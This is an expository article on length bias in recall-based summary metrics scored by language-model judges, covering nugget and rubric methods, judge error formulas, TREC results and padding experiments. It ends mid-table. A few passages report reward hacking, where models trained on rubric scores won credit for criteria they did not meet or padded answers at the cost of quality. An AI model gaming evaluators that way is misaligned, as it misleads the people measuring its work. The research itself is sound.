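# Length bias in recall-based summary metrics judged by language models, and how word limits and truncation control it

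## How a language model scores a summary for recall

Automatic summarization is the use of a computer program to condense one or more texts into a short one that keeps what matters. Researchers often evaluate these programs by measuring the recall of their summaries, also called coverage or completeness. Someone lists the key facts that a good summary should state, and a language model, called the judge, marks the ones that the summary does state. The score is the share of key facts marked. Key facts are also called nuggets, content units, checklist items or rubric criteria. The score doesn't penalize extra text, so longer summaries tend to score higher. Evaluators have several ways of controlling this length bias, but none of them is neutral.

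Scoring summaries for recall is older than language models. ROUGE, which Chin-Yew Lin introduced in 2004, counts how many of the words and word sequences in a reference summary, usually written by a person, also appear in the summary being scored. Because it matches strings, it can miss paraphrases. *LongRecall* (Ardestani, Kamalloo and Rafiei, 2025) gives the example of an answer about European directors that calls Federico Fellini "Il Maestro", which a string match misses. *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization* (Nenkova and Passonneau, 2004) proposed the Pyramid method, which compares meanings instead. As *On the Role of Summary Content Units in Text Summarization Evaluation* (2024) describes it, annotators read several reference summaries, write down each fact as a short phrase, and weight it by the number of references that contain it. They then check which of these facts a new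 summary contains. The method worked, but a person had to read every summary. Today's metrics still use a list of facts, but a language model reads the summaries.

### From key facts to a number

The list comes first. An evaluator can take the key facts from a reference summary, from the source documents themselves, or from experts who write down what a competent summary has to contain. This choice matters a good deal, because a fact that is missing from the list earns nothing for the summary that states it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RubricAtlas*, measured the effect on Chinese financial research. They pooled the analytical questions that professional reports of the same type address, and found that a single report typically covers only about half of them. When they scored ten AI systems on just the questions that one source report had covered, completeness rose by 10.5 points.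 The ranking of the systems moved too: its Kendall's τ with the original ranking was 0.60. (τ is a rank correlation, 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones.)

Many evaluators give all key facts the same weight, while others weight them by importance. *Autorubric* (2026) describes an example of the second approach, ResearcherBench, which is a set of 65 questions about AI research. Its criteria carry weights from 1 for a nice-to-have detail to 3 for a core finding, and only 14 percent of the criteria have a weight of 3.

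The judge then receives the summary and the key facts and gives each fact a verdict of yes, worth 1, or no, worth 0. Many evaluators add a "partial" verdict worth 0.5, and some use finer scales. *Dr.Credit* (2026) reports results on one benchmark with five levels from 0 to 1. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) has the judge mark each criterion from 0 to 4 and uses the weighted average as a reward for training a model. Finer scales are not clearly better. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared three judge models with human annotators and found agreement of 0.72 to 0.76 for yes-or-no verdicts, where 1 is perfect, but 0.53 to 0.57 when "partial" was available.

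The judge's accuracy also depends on how much it has to do at once. Ardestani and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5 Flash with two procedures. The first put every reference fact and every fact from the answer into a single prompt and had the model match them. The second narrowed the candidates for each reference fact with similarity filters that need little compute, so the model only had to decide whether a given candidate states the fact. On one set of questions with list-like answers, 36 percent of the matches were correct with the single prompt and 78 percent with the staged procedure. With the single prompt, the model often matched a reference fact to itself. However, *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (Dejl, Barry and colleagues, 2026) found that simply asking a model what a text leaves out worked surprisingly well compared with more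 elaborate methods, though it was less robust and gave less detail.

The last step is arithmetic. If wᵢ is the weight of key fact i and yᵢ the value of the verdict on it, then recall is

R = Σ wᵢyᵢ / Σ wᵢ

With equal weights and yes-or-no verdicts, R is the fraction of the list that the summary states. A system's score on a benchmark is the average of R over many summaries. The formula has no term for the summary's length, for anything it states beyond the list, or for whether its statements are true. Wang and colleagues state that their completeness score measures whether the required content is present, and that a report can score well on it with wrong facts or bad reasoning.

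Precision looks at the same match from the other side:

P = claims in the summary that match a key fact / all claims in the summary

F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. A precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.30 give an F1 of 0.45, while their ordinary average is 0.60. Because claims that aren't on the list lower precision, F1 can also serve as a length control.

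Some evaluators use the name F1 for a score that combines recall with something other than the precision defined by the formula above. The *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (2026) describes an F1 that combines the share of key facts a report covers with the degree to which cited sources support its sentences. A long, well-sourced digression lowers precision but not the score for source support.

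### Nuggets, checklists and rubrics

The longest-running method still in use comes from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of shared evaluations that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) organizes. In TREC's retrieval-augmented generation track, systems search a large document collection and write an answer from what they find, in effect summarizing many documents for one question. The scoring dates back to TREC's 2003 question-answering track, in which an assessor listed "nuggets", facts that a reader can mark as present or absent. The assessor labeled a nugget "vital" if a good answer had to contain it and "okay" otherwise.

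*The Great Nugget Recall* (Pradeep, Campos and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o both to list facts, called nuggets, and to check answers for them. The model reads the relevant documents in batches and updates a list of at most 30 nuggets as it goes, each 1 to 12 words long. It labels each nugget vital or okay, and the program keeps the top 20. GPT-4o then checks an answer against up to ten nuggets at a time and labels each nugget supported, partially supported or not supported. The main score, strict vital recall, is the share of vital nuggets that are fully supported.

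An example shows how much rides on these settings. Pradeep, Thakur and colleagues (2024), in *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, print the full verdicts on one GPT-4o answer to the question of how African rulers contributed to the triangular trade. The automatic list has 15 nuggets, 9 of them vital. The judge found full support for 4 vital nuggets and 2 okay ones, and partial support for 7 more. Strict vital recall is therefore 4/9, or 0.44. If all 15 nuggets count and partial support earns half credit, the same verdicts on the same text give 0.63. NIST assessors also edited a separate machine-written list for this question down to 18 nuggets, 6 of them vital, and an assessor marked the answer by hand. Only one vital nugget passed, for a score of 0.17. Two nuggets stood on both lists in identical words. The judge and the assessor both rejected the one that African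 rulers waged wars to capture more slaves. They split on the other, that African rulers transported captives to coastal slave forts: the judge accepted it and the assessor did not. (The answer mentions transport to the coast, but no forts.)

Most of this averages out over many questions. Pradeep and colleagues ranked 45 sets of system answers twice, once by the fully automatic score and once by a score based on human-edited nuggets and human verdicts, and the two rankings agreed with a τ of 0.887. Within single questions, the average τ was only 0.49. So the score ranks systems well but is a poor guide to whether a particular summary is complete. The judge was also stricter than the human assessors on identical nugget lists, granting full support to 27 percent of the nuggets compared with their 36 percent.

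The track has kept the basic design since. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes lists of items that several models draft independently and GPT-4.1 merges. *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (Zendel, Ran and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Sol gave the verdicts in the 2026 round and that the official results include strict recall over all items as well as over the vital ones.

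TREC needs a new list for every question. *GAVEL* (Dou, Mamut and Xu, 2026) uses one list for a whole genre, summaries of US civil rights lawsuits. The list has 26 items, adapted from an earlier benchmark called ExpertLongBench, including the filing date, the judge's name, the remedy each side seeks and the terms of any settlement. The key facts are the values that an expert's reference summary gives for these items. A language model extracts the values from both the reference and the summary under test, then compares them. For an item with one value, a match earns 1, one value containing the other earns 0.5, and different values earn 0. If an item has several values, such as a series of court rulings, the model pairs them one by one.

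GAVEL has no explicit weights, but its final calculation pools the values from all 26 items, so items with more values count more. In a lawsuit with ten rulings and one filing date, the rulings count ten times as much as the date. The main checklist score is F1 rather than recall. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the 12 models that Dou and colleagues tested, reached a precision of 66.6 and a recall of 55.3 out of 100, and they conclude that models omit facts more than they invent them. That seems broadly right, though a value counts against precision whenever the expert's summary lacks it, even if the value is true. They also found facts that fit none of the 26 items in 78 percent of the expert summaries, 6.8 per summary on average, and they score these separately.

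The third kind of instrument is the rubric for long reports, such as those "deep research" agents produce after many rounds of web search. Sharma and colleagues had human experts write 2,593 criteria for 101 requests. Some criteria are key facts, while others concern clarity or whether the report followed instructions. Each criterion has a weight from −5 to +5, and negative weights mark faults such as factual errors, irrelevance or verbosity. The score is the weighted sum of all verdicts divided by the sum of the positive weights, so a fault lowers it. Unlike plain recall, this score can fall when a report rambles, but only if the rubric includes a criterion against rambling.

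In *RubricAtlas*, Wang and colleagues break each analytical question into required results and each result into yes-or-no checkpoints. They then average the scores upward through the levels, so splitting one analysis into more checkpoints does not increase its weight. *RubricAtlas* gives a weight of 10 to questions that most expert reports address and 20 to those that fewer address, on the grounds that the rarer questions show analytical depth. The Pyramid method instead gives more weight to what most references share. Both approaches are defensible, and they could easily rank the same two reports in opposite orders.

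### One grade or many verdicts

All these judges check the summary against a list. Another very common kind of judge gives the summary a single overall grade, say from 1 to 5, or picks the better of two summaries. An overall grade mixes content, style and readability in unspecified proportions, and the judge may favor long text simply because it is long. A judge with a list can give credit only for what is on the list, and anyone can check each verdict against the text.

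Overall judgments also tend to be less stable. Zendel and colleagues compared their own system with a baseline on 20 topics, and their win rate went from 17.5 to 45 percent when they changed only the model that picked the better answer. *GAVEL* includes ratings of writing style on a 1-to-5 scale alongside its checklist. On those ratings, the best judge reached a Cohen's κ of only 0.157 with human raters, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The human raters also agreed only weakly with one another about style.

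None of this makes recall the better measure of quality. In the first batch of the 2026 TREC evaluation, one of Zendel and colleagues' systems scored higher than another on strict recall over all items, 0.887 to 0.821. But human assessors comparing the same reports as wholes preferred the lower-recall system on 13 of 17 topics. The assessors evidently valued something in the reports that the list of items did not cover.

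### Three invented systems

To illustrate the length problem, suppose an evaluator has 20 equally weighted key facts about one source document, and the judge answers only yes or no. Three systems summarize the document, and each claim that matches a key fact matches exactly one.

| System (invented) | Words | Claims | Key facts stated | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 12 | 9 of 20 | 0.45 |
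| B | 240 | 20 | 12 of 20 | 0.60 |
| C | 400 | 32 | 14 of 20 | 0.70 |

C has the highest recall of the three summarizers by a comfortable margin. But it used more than three times as many words as A to state five more key facts, and 18 of its 32 claims match nothing on the list, so its higher recall may not make it the best summarizer.

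## Why longer summaries score higher

In the invented example, System C had 280 more words than System A in which to state key facts, which would help it even with a judge that never makes mistakes. Real judges sometimes credit a fact that isn't there, and a longer text gives them more chances to do so. Some judges also seem to score text higher simply because it is long. All of this can raise a score even if the summarizer is no better at picking out what matters, though the extra points are sometimes deserved.

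### Room for more facts

If a judge is perfect, crediting a key fact exactly when the summary states it, adding a sentence to the end of a summary generally doesn't lower recall. The summary still states everything it did before, so recall rises if the new sentence states another key fact and otherwise stays the same. There are minor exceptions, since a sentence could retract an earlier one, and some rubrics, like that of Sharma and colleagues, subtract points for faults. Precision can fall, but an evaluator who reports only recall won't see it.

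This argument assumes that sentences are added to a fixed text, but a model asked for a longer summary writes a new one. In practice, the new summary keeps most of the shorter one's content. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) compared summaries of the same texts at several lengths and found that longer summaries largely expand on shorter ones.

If all the key facts come from the source document, a word-for-word copy of it contains every one of them and gets the maximum score of 1. Adding a second check doesn't necessarily prevent this. In Mastra's *Summarization scorer*, a metric for developers of AI agents, one model call writes questions based on the source, by default at most ten, so that the answer to each is "yes" according to the source. Another call answers them from the summary alone, and the share of "yes" answers is the coverage score.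 The metric also computes the share of the summary's claims that the source supports, and the final score is the lower of the two. This guards against invented facts but not against copying, because the source supports everything in a copy. Mastra tells users that "Length plays no part in the score" and suggests that they add their own length check if compression matters to them.

A copy of the source scores below 1 only if the list contains facts the source lacks, for instance because experts wrote the list from their own knowledge. In the TREC track, the source is too large to copy, and in 2026 it was a collection of about 563 million documents. But the argument about added sentences still applies, up to the track's limit of 1,024 words per report.

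How fast does recall rise? A simple model gives a rough idea. Let q be the probability that any one sentence states a given key fact. The sentence misses the fact with probability 1 − q, and if the sentences are independent, all n of them miss it with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The summary states the fact if at least one sentence does, so

expected recall = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With q = 0.04, this gives 0.34 for 10 sentences, 0.56 for 20 and 0.80 for 40. The writer's skill is the same in all three cases. The gains shrink as the text grows because more of the facts that a sentence might state are already there. With 20 key facts on the list, the first sentence adds 0.8 of a fact on average and the forty-first adds 0.16. *The Summary Loop* (2021) reports a similar pattern for human-written news summaries. A model could fill in 48 percent of the blanks in an article when given a 9-word headline, and 73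 percent when given a 45-word summary.

The formula treats each sentence as independent of the earlier ones. (The key facts needn't be independent of one another, because expected recall is the average of their probabilities.) Real writers depart from this in two ways, which have opposite effects on how much length helps. First, they avoid repeating themselves, whereas under the formula a writer of 40 sentences states the average key fact 1.6 times. A writer who kept up the same rate and never repeated a fact would cover the whole list in 25 sentences, so length would raise that writer's score even more than the curve suggests.

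Real writers also put the important facts first. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience* had language models summarize texts in 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words and measured how fully each summary answered a set of questions. For abstracts of clinical trials, the summaries did well on basic questions, such as what condition the trial treated, even at 10 words. Details such as the study design and the statistical significance of the results mostly appeared at 100 words or more. The curve can reflect this if q varies between facts. Suppose half the key facts are important ones with q = 0.07 and half are details with q = 0.01, so that the average is still 0.04:

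| Sentences | Recall, q = 0.04 for all facts | Recall, half 0.07 and half 0.01 | Important facts only | Details only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.77 | 0.18 |
| 40 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.33 |

After 40 sentences, recall rises more slowly because the summary already covers nearly all the important facts, and most further gains come from details. Recall measured against a list of only the vital facts should therefore stop rising with length sooner than recall measured against a list of all the facts.

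The curve also suggests that System A could well be a better summarizer than System C, despite scoring lower. A reached a recall of 0.45 in 120 words. If it followed the simple curve up to C's 400 words, it would reach 0.86, well above C's 0.70. It would probably fall short of 0.86, because its first 120 words presumably covered the easiest facts.

### Mistakes by the judge

Let t be the rate at which the judge finds key facts that the summary does state, and f the rate at which it credits facts that are absent. If R is the true recall, then

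measured recall = R·t + (1 − R)·f

This is the standard relation for any imperfect yes-or-no test, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to language models as judges.

Suppose a 10-sentence summary states half the key facts, and is then padded to 40 sentences without stating any more of them. If each sentence has a 1 in 500 chance of misleading the judge into crediting a given absent fact, f is about 0.02 at 10 sentences and 0.08 at 40. With t = 0.95, measured recall rises 3 points, from 0.485 to 0.515. The gain is larger when true recall is lower, because more facts are absent. With a true recall of 0.2, the same rise in f adds almost 5 points.

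Values of f in this range are realistic. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, built short answers to science questions from known pieces, so the right verdict on every checklist item was certain. Claude Haiku 4.5, as the judge, rejected only 0.1 percent of the items that were present but accepted 10.4 percent of those that were absent. For example, one answer about how a refrigerator works mentioned that expansion cools the refrigerant. The judge credited it with stating that the liquid passes through an expansion valve, though the answer never mentioned a valve. The test covers only one judge, and f may be lower on ordinary text because many of the absent items were deliberately replaced with similar sentences.

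Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, looked at why judges make such mistakes. They trained models to answer medical and science questions, using a judge's rubric score as the reward, and collected 53,447 cases in which that judge credited a criterion that three stronger models all rejected. In 36 percent of the cases, the criterion asked for several things and the answer supplied only some. In 35 percent, the judge treated something as stated when the answer had not stated it. In the rest, it accepted a related idea or a passage on the same general topic.

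All of these mistakes are easier to make when the text contains more about the subject. That is a reason to expect f to grow with length, but neither study measured f at different lengths. Wang and colleagues padded reports and found no detectable rise in completeness, which is some evidence against a large effect. Their judge selects the passages relevant to a question and bases its verdicts only on those, which may protect it from padding. I think the two results suggest that near misses raise f much more than filler does.

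A judge's error rate can also change once people start optimizing for its scores. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model on medical questions with rewards from GPT-4o-mini, a weak judge. Of the criteria the judge newly credited, the share that three stronger models all rejected rose from 39 to 65 percent during training. With a stronger judge, that share stayed between 15 and 21 percent.

An evaluator who knows t and f can work backwards from the measured score. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates both rates on a calibration set with known answers and solves the formula for the true value:

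R = (measured recall − f) / (t − f)

This correction doesn't remove the effect of length if the evaluator uses one value of f for every text. In the padding example, correcting the longer summary with f = 0.02 gives a recall of 0.53, but the true recall is 0.50. The evaluator would need to estimate f separately for short and long summaries.

Length can also lower a summary's score, because a judge may overlook things in a long text. The best evidence comes from machine translation, where judges mark errors. Domhan and Zhu (2025), in *Same evaluation, more tokens*, gave three models the same translations in pieces that averaged 103, 507 and 2,713 tokens (words or parts of words). The models marked fewer errors in total when the pieces were longer, and two of the three also became worse at ranking translation systems. This may be partly because models tend to keep their answers short. Claude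 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 300 tokens of error notes on a whole document, but about 1,000 when it evaluated the same document in segments. Showing the judge the whole document and asking about one sentence at a time largely solved the problem.

A judge with a list of key facts has less reason to stop early, since the list fixes how many verdicts it must give. It can still miss a fact in the middle of a long summary, which lowers t. In the padding example, a fall in t from 0.95 to 0.89 would cancel the 3 points gained from false credit. Judge error could therefore favor long or short summaries, depending on whether t or the rate of false credit changes more.

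Translation judges can penalize length in another way. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Penalizing Length*, extended error-free translations with more error-free text. Scores from Gemini judges fell by 1.7 to 8.5 points out of 100 as the text grew from one segment to five, because the judges reported errors that weren't there. Crediting a summary with a key fact it doesn't contain is the same kind of mistake, but it raises the score instead of lowering it. Findings about length from metrics that count errors therefore don't automatically apply to metrics that count facts.

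### Judges that like long text

A judge that gives an overall grade can reward length directly. *Beyond Recall* (2026), a study of AI personalization, graded a model's predictions and found a correlation of 0.60 between length and score when the model had no information. The model padded those answers with hedges and loosely related facts, which the judges may have treated as effort. When the model had relevant facts, the correlation was close to zero. Judges may reward length mainly when an answer contains little else to grade.

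Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, propose a more general account. They split the quality that a judge perceives in an answer into two parts:

quality ∝ desirability + information mass

Desirability covers things like correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language, and doesn't depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, and it tends to grow with length. Hu and colleagues measure it as conditional entropy, which is roughly how much information the answer adds beyond the question.

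They tested the split with GPT-4 as both writer and judge. Repeating an answer three times made it longer without adding information, and the repeated version lost to the original more often than it won, so length alone didn't raise the win rate. Asking for detailed answers raised information mass and the win rate, and asking for concise ones lowered both. People preferred the detailed answers to GPT-4's ordinary ones 62 percent of the time, close to the GPT-4 judge's 66 percent.

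Desirability and information are harder to separate than the formula implies. When GPT-4 filled its answers with broad, unrelated details, they lost heavily despite having about as much information as the originals. Hu and colleagues attribute this to low desirability, so desirability has to cover relevance as well as correctness and tone, because entropy measures the amount of information whether or not it is wanted.

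A list of key facts makes that distinction crudely, and repetition doesn't raise the score because each fact counts once. Word-overlap scores such as ROUGE are more exposed to repetition. *Blind to the Human Touch* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) warns that longer texts can inflate them by duplicating parts of the reference. Key-fact scoring also leaves out most of desirability. A judge's general preference for length can have little effect on clear yes-or-no questions, but it could matter more where the judge has discretion, such as when it chooses between "partial" and "full" support or decides whether a report covers a topic thoroughly.

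### When the extra points are deserved

Zhang and colleagues define length bias as the average score of texts of a given length minus their true quality, but true quality is hard to define. A lawyer who will rely on a case summary instead of reading the file wants every ruling in it, so a summary that takes 200 more words to include them all deserves its higher score. Someone deciding whether to open the file may want three sentences, and the same 200 words make the summary worse for that reader. The judge model's verdicts can be correct in both cases, so whether the higher score is a bias depends on what the evaluator set out to measure. Credit for facts that the summary doesn't state is undeserved in either case.

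Some gains in recall come with a loss of quality. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained models on checklist scores that add up, so a model that got the main decision wrong could make up the points with material nobody had asked for. Coverage rose, but appropriateness, judged by physicians' criteria not used in training, fell below that of the untrained model. Cutting the answers by 42 percent didn't restore appropriateness, so the problem was their content and not only their length. Mahmoud and colleagues found something similar even with a strong judge. Judges with the rubric preferred the trained model, but judges without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

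In the TREC comparison where assessors preferred the system with lower recall, that system also wrote the shorter report on 15 of 17 topics, averaging 805 words to the other's 951. But Zendel and colleagues found no significant association between the difference in length on a topic and the strength of the preference, so the result doesn't show that readers dislike length itself. The preferred reports were also easier to read on every topic, but that didn't predict the strength of the preference either.

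### Ability and length

Length and recall can be correlated without length causing the higher scores, because a model that finds more evidence may have more to report. Among the systems that Zendel and colleagues entered in the 2026 TREC track, the one with the longest reports averaged 937 words across the 119 topics, and the one with the shortest averaged 389. On the first batch of topics, strict recall over all items was 0.887 for the longer-writing system and 0.622 for the other. But the two systems used different language models and search procedures, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to length. A third system had the highest recall, 0.909, with an average of 834 words.

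In exam grading, the effect of length is hard to separate from the effect of completeness. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, had six model configurations answer 24 exam questions and then grade all the answers against rubrics. Longer answers to the same question scored higher, with a median rank correlation between length and score of 0.60 to 0.74 for every judge. But one family of models wrote answers 2.3 times as long as the other's, and the two families' average scores were almost the same, 0.875 and 0.868. Lin concludes that the judges rewarded completeness, and that length correlated with score because more complete answers to a question are usually longer.

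That is plausible, and the scores of the family that wrote less support it, since they ranged from 0.790 to 0.934 with hardly any change in length. But the family that wrote more may have been less able and matched the other's scores by writing more. The averages of only two families can't rule this out.

On the recall curve, a difference in length can reverse or inflate the gap between two writers. With 10 sentences each, a writer with q = 0.05 scores 0.40 and a weaker writer with q = 0.04 scores 0.34. If the weaker writer uses 13 sentences, it moves ahead with 0.41. If the better writer uses 20 sentences and the weaker one stays at 10, the gap grows to 31 points, of which only 7 or 8 reflect the difference in skill. An evaluator can't distinguish these situations from the final scores alone and has to vary the length while keeping the writer the same.

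## How large the length effect is

The best estimate of the length effect comes from research reports, where reports twice as long tend to score about 4 to 6 points higher out of 100, depending on the judge. But adding filler to such reports produced no detectable gain. Other estimates range from around zero to about 12 points per doubling, partly because the studies measured different things, and only a few of them looked at summaries. Most researchers compared texts that already differed in length, and usually in other ways too, so their estimates don't isolate the effect of length.

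### Metrics before language-model judges

The first systematic measurements predate the judges discussed here. *Length Does Matter* (Guo and Vosoughi, 2023) tested 14 automatic metrics on machine-written summaries of news stories, how-to articles and Reddit posts. Eleven of the metrics, including several versions of ROUGE, mainly count matching words or characters. The other three, including BERTScore, use neural networks.

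Guo and Vosoughi fitted a statistical model that predicts a summary's score from the lengths of the article, the reference summary and the summary itself. For most metrics, the predicted score rose when a summary moved up ten percentiles in length, for instance from the 50th to the 60th, while the other two lengths stayed the same. ROUGE-1, which counts single words, rose by 0.72 points out of 100 on news and 1.43 on how-to articles.

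Longer summaries may have scored higher because they were better, so Guo and Vosoughi repeated the analysis with the summaries shuffled. Each metric then compared a summary with the reference for a different article. Because these summaries described the wrong articles, any remaining gain from length must come from the metric.

| Gain per ten percentiles of length | News, matched | News, shuffled | How-to, matched | How-to, shuffled |
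|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 (single words) | 0.72 | 0.46 | 1.43 | 0.86 |
| ROUGE-2 (word pairs) | 0.39 | 0.03 | 1.10 | 0.44 |
| BERTScore | 0.27 | −0.42 | 0.26 | −1.05 |

ROUGE-1 kept about 60 percent of its length effect after shuffling, presumably because a longer text contains more common words that match almost any reference. ROUGE-2 kept less than 10 percent on news, where two unrelated texts rarely share a pair of adjacent words, but 40 percent on how-to articles. BERTScore gave longer summaries lower scores once the summaries no longer matched their references. So even within one study, the share of the length effect that was pure bias depended heavily on the metric and the kind of text.

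The same shuffle would be a good test of a language-model judge. Nearly all the credit a judge gave to a mismatched summary would be false, so an evaluator could see directly whether false credit grew with length.

*LLMs as Narcissistic Evaluators* (Liu, Moosavi and Lin, 2023) studied 20 early evaluators that score a summary by the probability a language model assigns to its words. It mainly found that these evaluators favor text from the model they are built on, but some also favored longer summaries. These evaluators don't judge individual facts, so the result is only weak evidence of how a judge with a list of facts behaves.

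### Longer research reports

The most informative study of such a judge is the one of Chinese financial research by Wang and colleagues. Ten AI agents each wrote a report on the same 98 tasks, and two judge models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GPT-6-luna, scored all 980 reports for completeness from 0 to 100. Wang and colleagues then estimated how the score changes with the logarithm of a report's length:

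difference in score = b × ln(longer length / shorter length)

The slope b was 9.2 points under DeepSeek (standard error 1.7) and 5.7 under GPT-6-luna (standard error 1.3). Since ln 2 is about 0.69, a report twice as long scores 6.4 points higher under DeepSeek and 4.0 higher under GPT-6-luna. Because the effect is logarithmic, going from 1,000 to 2,000 words adds as many points as going from 2,000 to 4,000, so the gain per word shrinks as the report grows, much as it does on the recall curve.

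These effects are large compared with the differences between agents. With DeepSeek as the judge, the ten agents' averages ranged from 49.4 to 59.5, and those ranked third to seventh were within 1.5 points of one another. If the slope reflected only the effect of length, writing 20 percent more would add 1.7 points, enough to move an agent from seventh place to third.

The length effect probably reflects more than length itself. The regression removes the average differences between agents and between tasks, so the effect can't simply come from better agents writing more or some topics calling for longer reports. An agent's report still tends to score higher when it is longer than expected for that agent and task. But an agent that happens to find more material on a topic will tend to write more and cover more of the required analysis. Within tasks, the number of pages an agent read correlated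 with the length of its report at 0.44. When Wang and colleagues added page reads to the regression for DeepSeek, the length slope only fell to 8.6, so the amount of reading explains little of the effect, although a page count is a crude measure of how much an agent learned.

Reports by human analysts show a similar pattern. Wang and colleagues measured the share of analytical questions for a given report type that each published report addressed. The shortest third covered 50 percent of the questions and the longest third 63 percent. No one had asked these analysts to maximize a completeness score, so it seems that longer reports often contain more analysis.

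Differences in content can't explain the gap between the two judges' slopes, because both judges read the same reports. Across the ten agents, DeepSeek's score minus GPT-6-luna's had a correlation of 0.82 with average report length. This difference was 0.9 points above its average for Claude Opus 5.5, which wrote the longest reports, and 1.4 points below it for Kimi K3, which wrote the shortest. Both deviations are uncertain, and the interval for Claude's includes zero. But if the pattern is real, either DeepSeek gives more false credit to long reports or GPT-6-luna overlooks more of what they contain.

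### Adding filler and removing content

To separate length from content, Wang and colleagues lengthened 30 of the reports by 40 percent without adding relevant analysis. In one version they inserted text from a different kind of research, and in the other they duplicated paragraphs. The judges then scored the padded reports and rescored the originals. DeepSeek's scores for identical text fell by 2.5 points on the second pass, so the table shows the effect of padding relative to that pass, with 95 percent intervals.

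| Added text | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | GPT-6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | +1.1 (−0.9 to 3.2) | +0.8 (−1.4 to 3.0) |
| Duplicated | +0.5 (−1.3 to 2.5) | 0.0 (−2.1 to 2.1) |

None of the four effects is distinguishable from zero, but the experiment was small and generally rules out only effects above about 3 points. The slopes from the full set of reports predict that 40 percent more text would raise scores by 3.1 points under DeepSeek and 1.9 under GPT-6-luna. Three of the four intervals include the predicted value. The exception is duplicated text under DeepSeek, whose effect was clearly smaller than predicted. Irrelevant text could therefore still raise scores modestly.

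Removing content had a much clearer effect. In each of the same reports, Wang and colleagues deleted every passage that answered one question. The average score on those questions, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.64 to 0.21 with DeepSeek as the judge and from 0.57 to 0.19 with GPT-6-luna. Scores on questions that didn't depend on the deleted passages changed by about 0.03, roughly as much as when the judges rescored unchanged text. If the judges had been responding to the reports' overall length, the deletions should have lowered these scores too, though perhaps by too little to notice.

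The deletion results also suggest how the slope can be steep while padding has little effect. Each report has about nine questions, so losing 0.43 on one of them lowers the score by nearly 5 points out of 100. A report that is twice as long therefore needs to answer only one or two more questions to gain the 6.4 points that DeepSeek's slope predicts. Longer reports in the main sample could easily have done that, but the padded ones couldn't, because Wang and colleagues had added nothing that answered a question.

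The padding in this experiment was also fairly easy for a judge to disregard. The judge first selects the relevant passages, so it can drop text about another subject early on, and a duplicated paragraph gives it no new evidence. But a model that has to fill more space usually restates a point in vaguer terms, adds general background, or announces a comparison without carrying it out. Wang and colleagues didn't test this kind of empty but on-topic expansion. It could well raise scores more, since judges are most prone to credit a missing fact when the text says something close to it.

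### Long and short writers

The exam answers that Lin studied also allow a comparison between models that habitually write different amounts, and the results seem to conflict. Longer answers to the same question tended to score higher, but Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 0.875 with about 520 characters per answer, and GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 0.868 with about 230. With both models at their highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 0.055 higher.

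An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose one writer's three answers to a question have 200, 230 and 260 characters and score 0.78, 0.90 and 0.93. Another writer's answers have 480, 520 and 560 characters and score 0.80, 0.85 and 0.96. Each writer's longer answers score higher, and the rank correlation across all six is 0.54. But both writers average 0.87, even though one uses more than twice as much text. Lin calls this aggregation reversal, also known as Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship that holds within groups disappears or reverses in the combined data. According to Lin, longer answers to the same question tend to be more complete, but the difference between the two models is mostly stylistic.

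The choice of statistic may also contribute. A rank correlation does not reflect the size of the differences, and a median is little affected by extreme questions. If longer answers scored slightly higher on most questions and much lower on a few, the median correlation would be high, but the average scores could still be equal.

Lin's result is good evidence that a judge with a clear rubric doesn't award marks in proportion to length, but weaker evidence that length has no effect at all. With only 24 questions, a real difference of a few points between the two models could have gone unnoticed. Many of the answers also scored close to full marks, and the rubrics had at most four criteria. Once an exam answer has met all of them, more text can't raise its score, whereas a summary scored against 20 or 30 key facts rarely includes them all.

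The best available data on summaries come from Dou and colleagues, who had 12 models each summarize 100 civil rights lawsuits. Across individual summaries, the correlation between length and overall score was 0.31. It was −0.11 among the six proprietary models and 0.20 among the six open-source models. Dou and colleagues conclude that most of the overall correlation arises because the weaker open-source models also write less.

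However, their overall score isn't recall. Most of it is F1, which already charges for facts that the expert's summary lacks, and a tenth of it is similarity in writing style. Recall and precision taken separately give a different picture. Using each model's averages over the 100 cases, length correlates with recall at 0.79 and with precision at −0.71. The two partly cancel in F1. Six of the models show the pattern:

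| Model | Words | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3 27B | 270 | 37.8 | 64.7 | 45.8 |
| GPT-oss 20B | 391 | 49.2 | 61.5 | 52.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 476 | 55.3 | 66.6 | 59.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 559 | 59.3 | 57.4 | 56.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 712 | 49.4 | 63.3 | 53.8 |
| GPT-5 | 943 | 58.1 | 54.7 | 54.7 |

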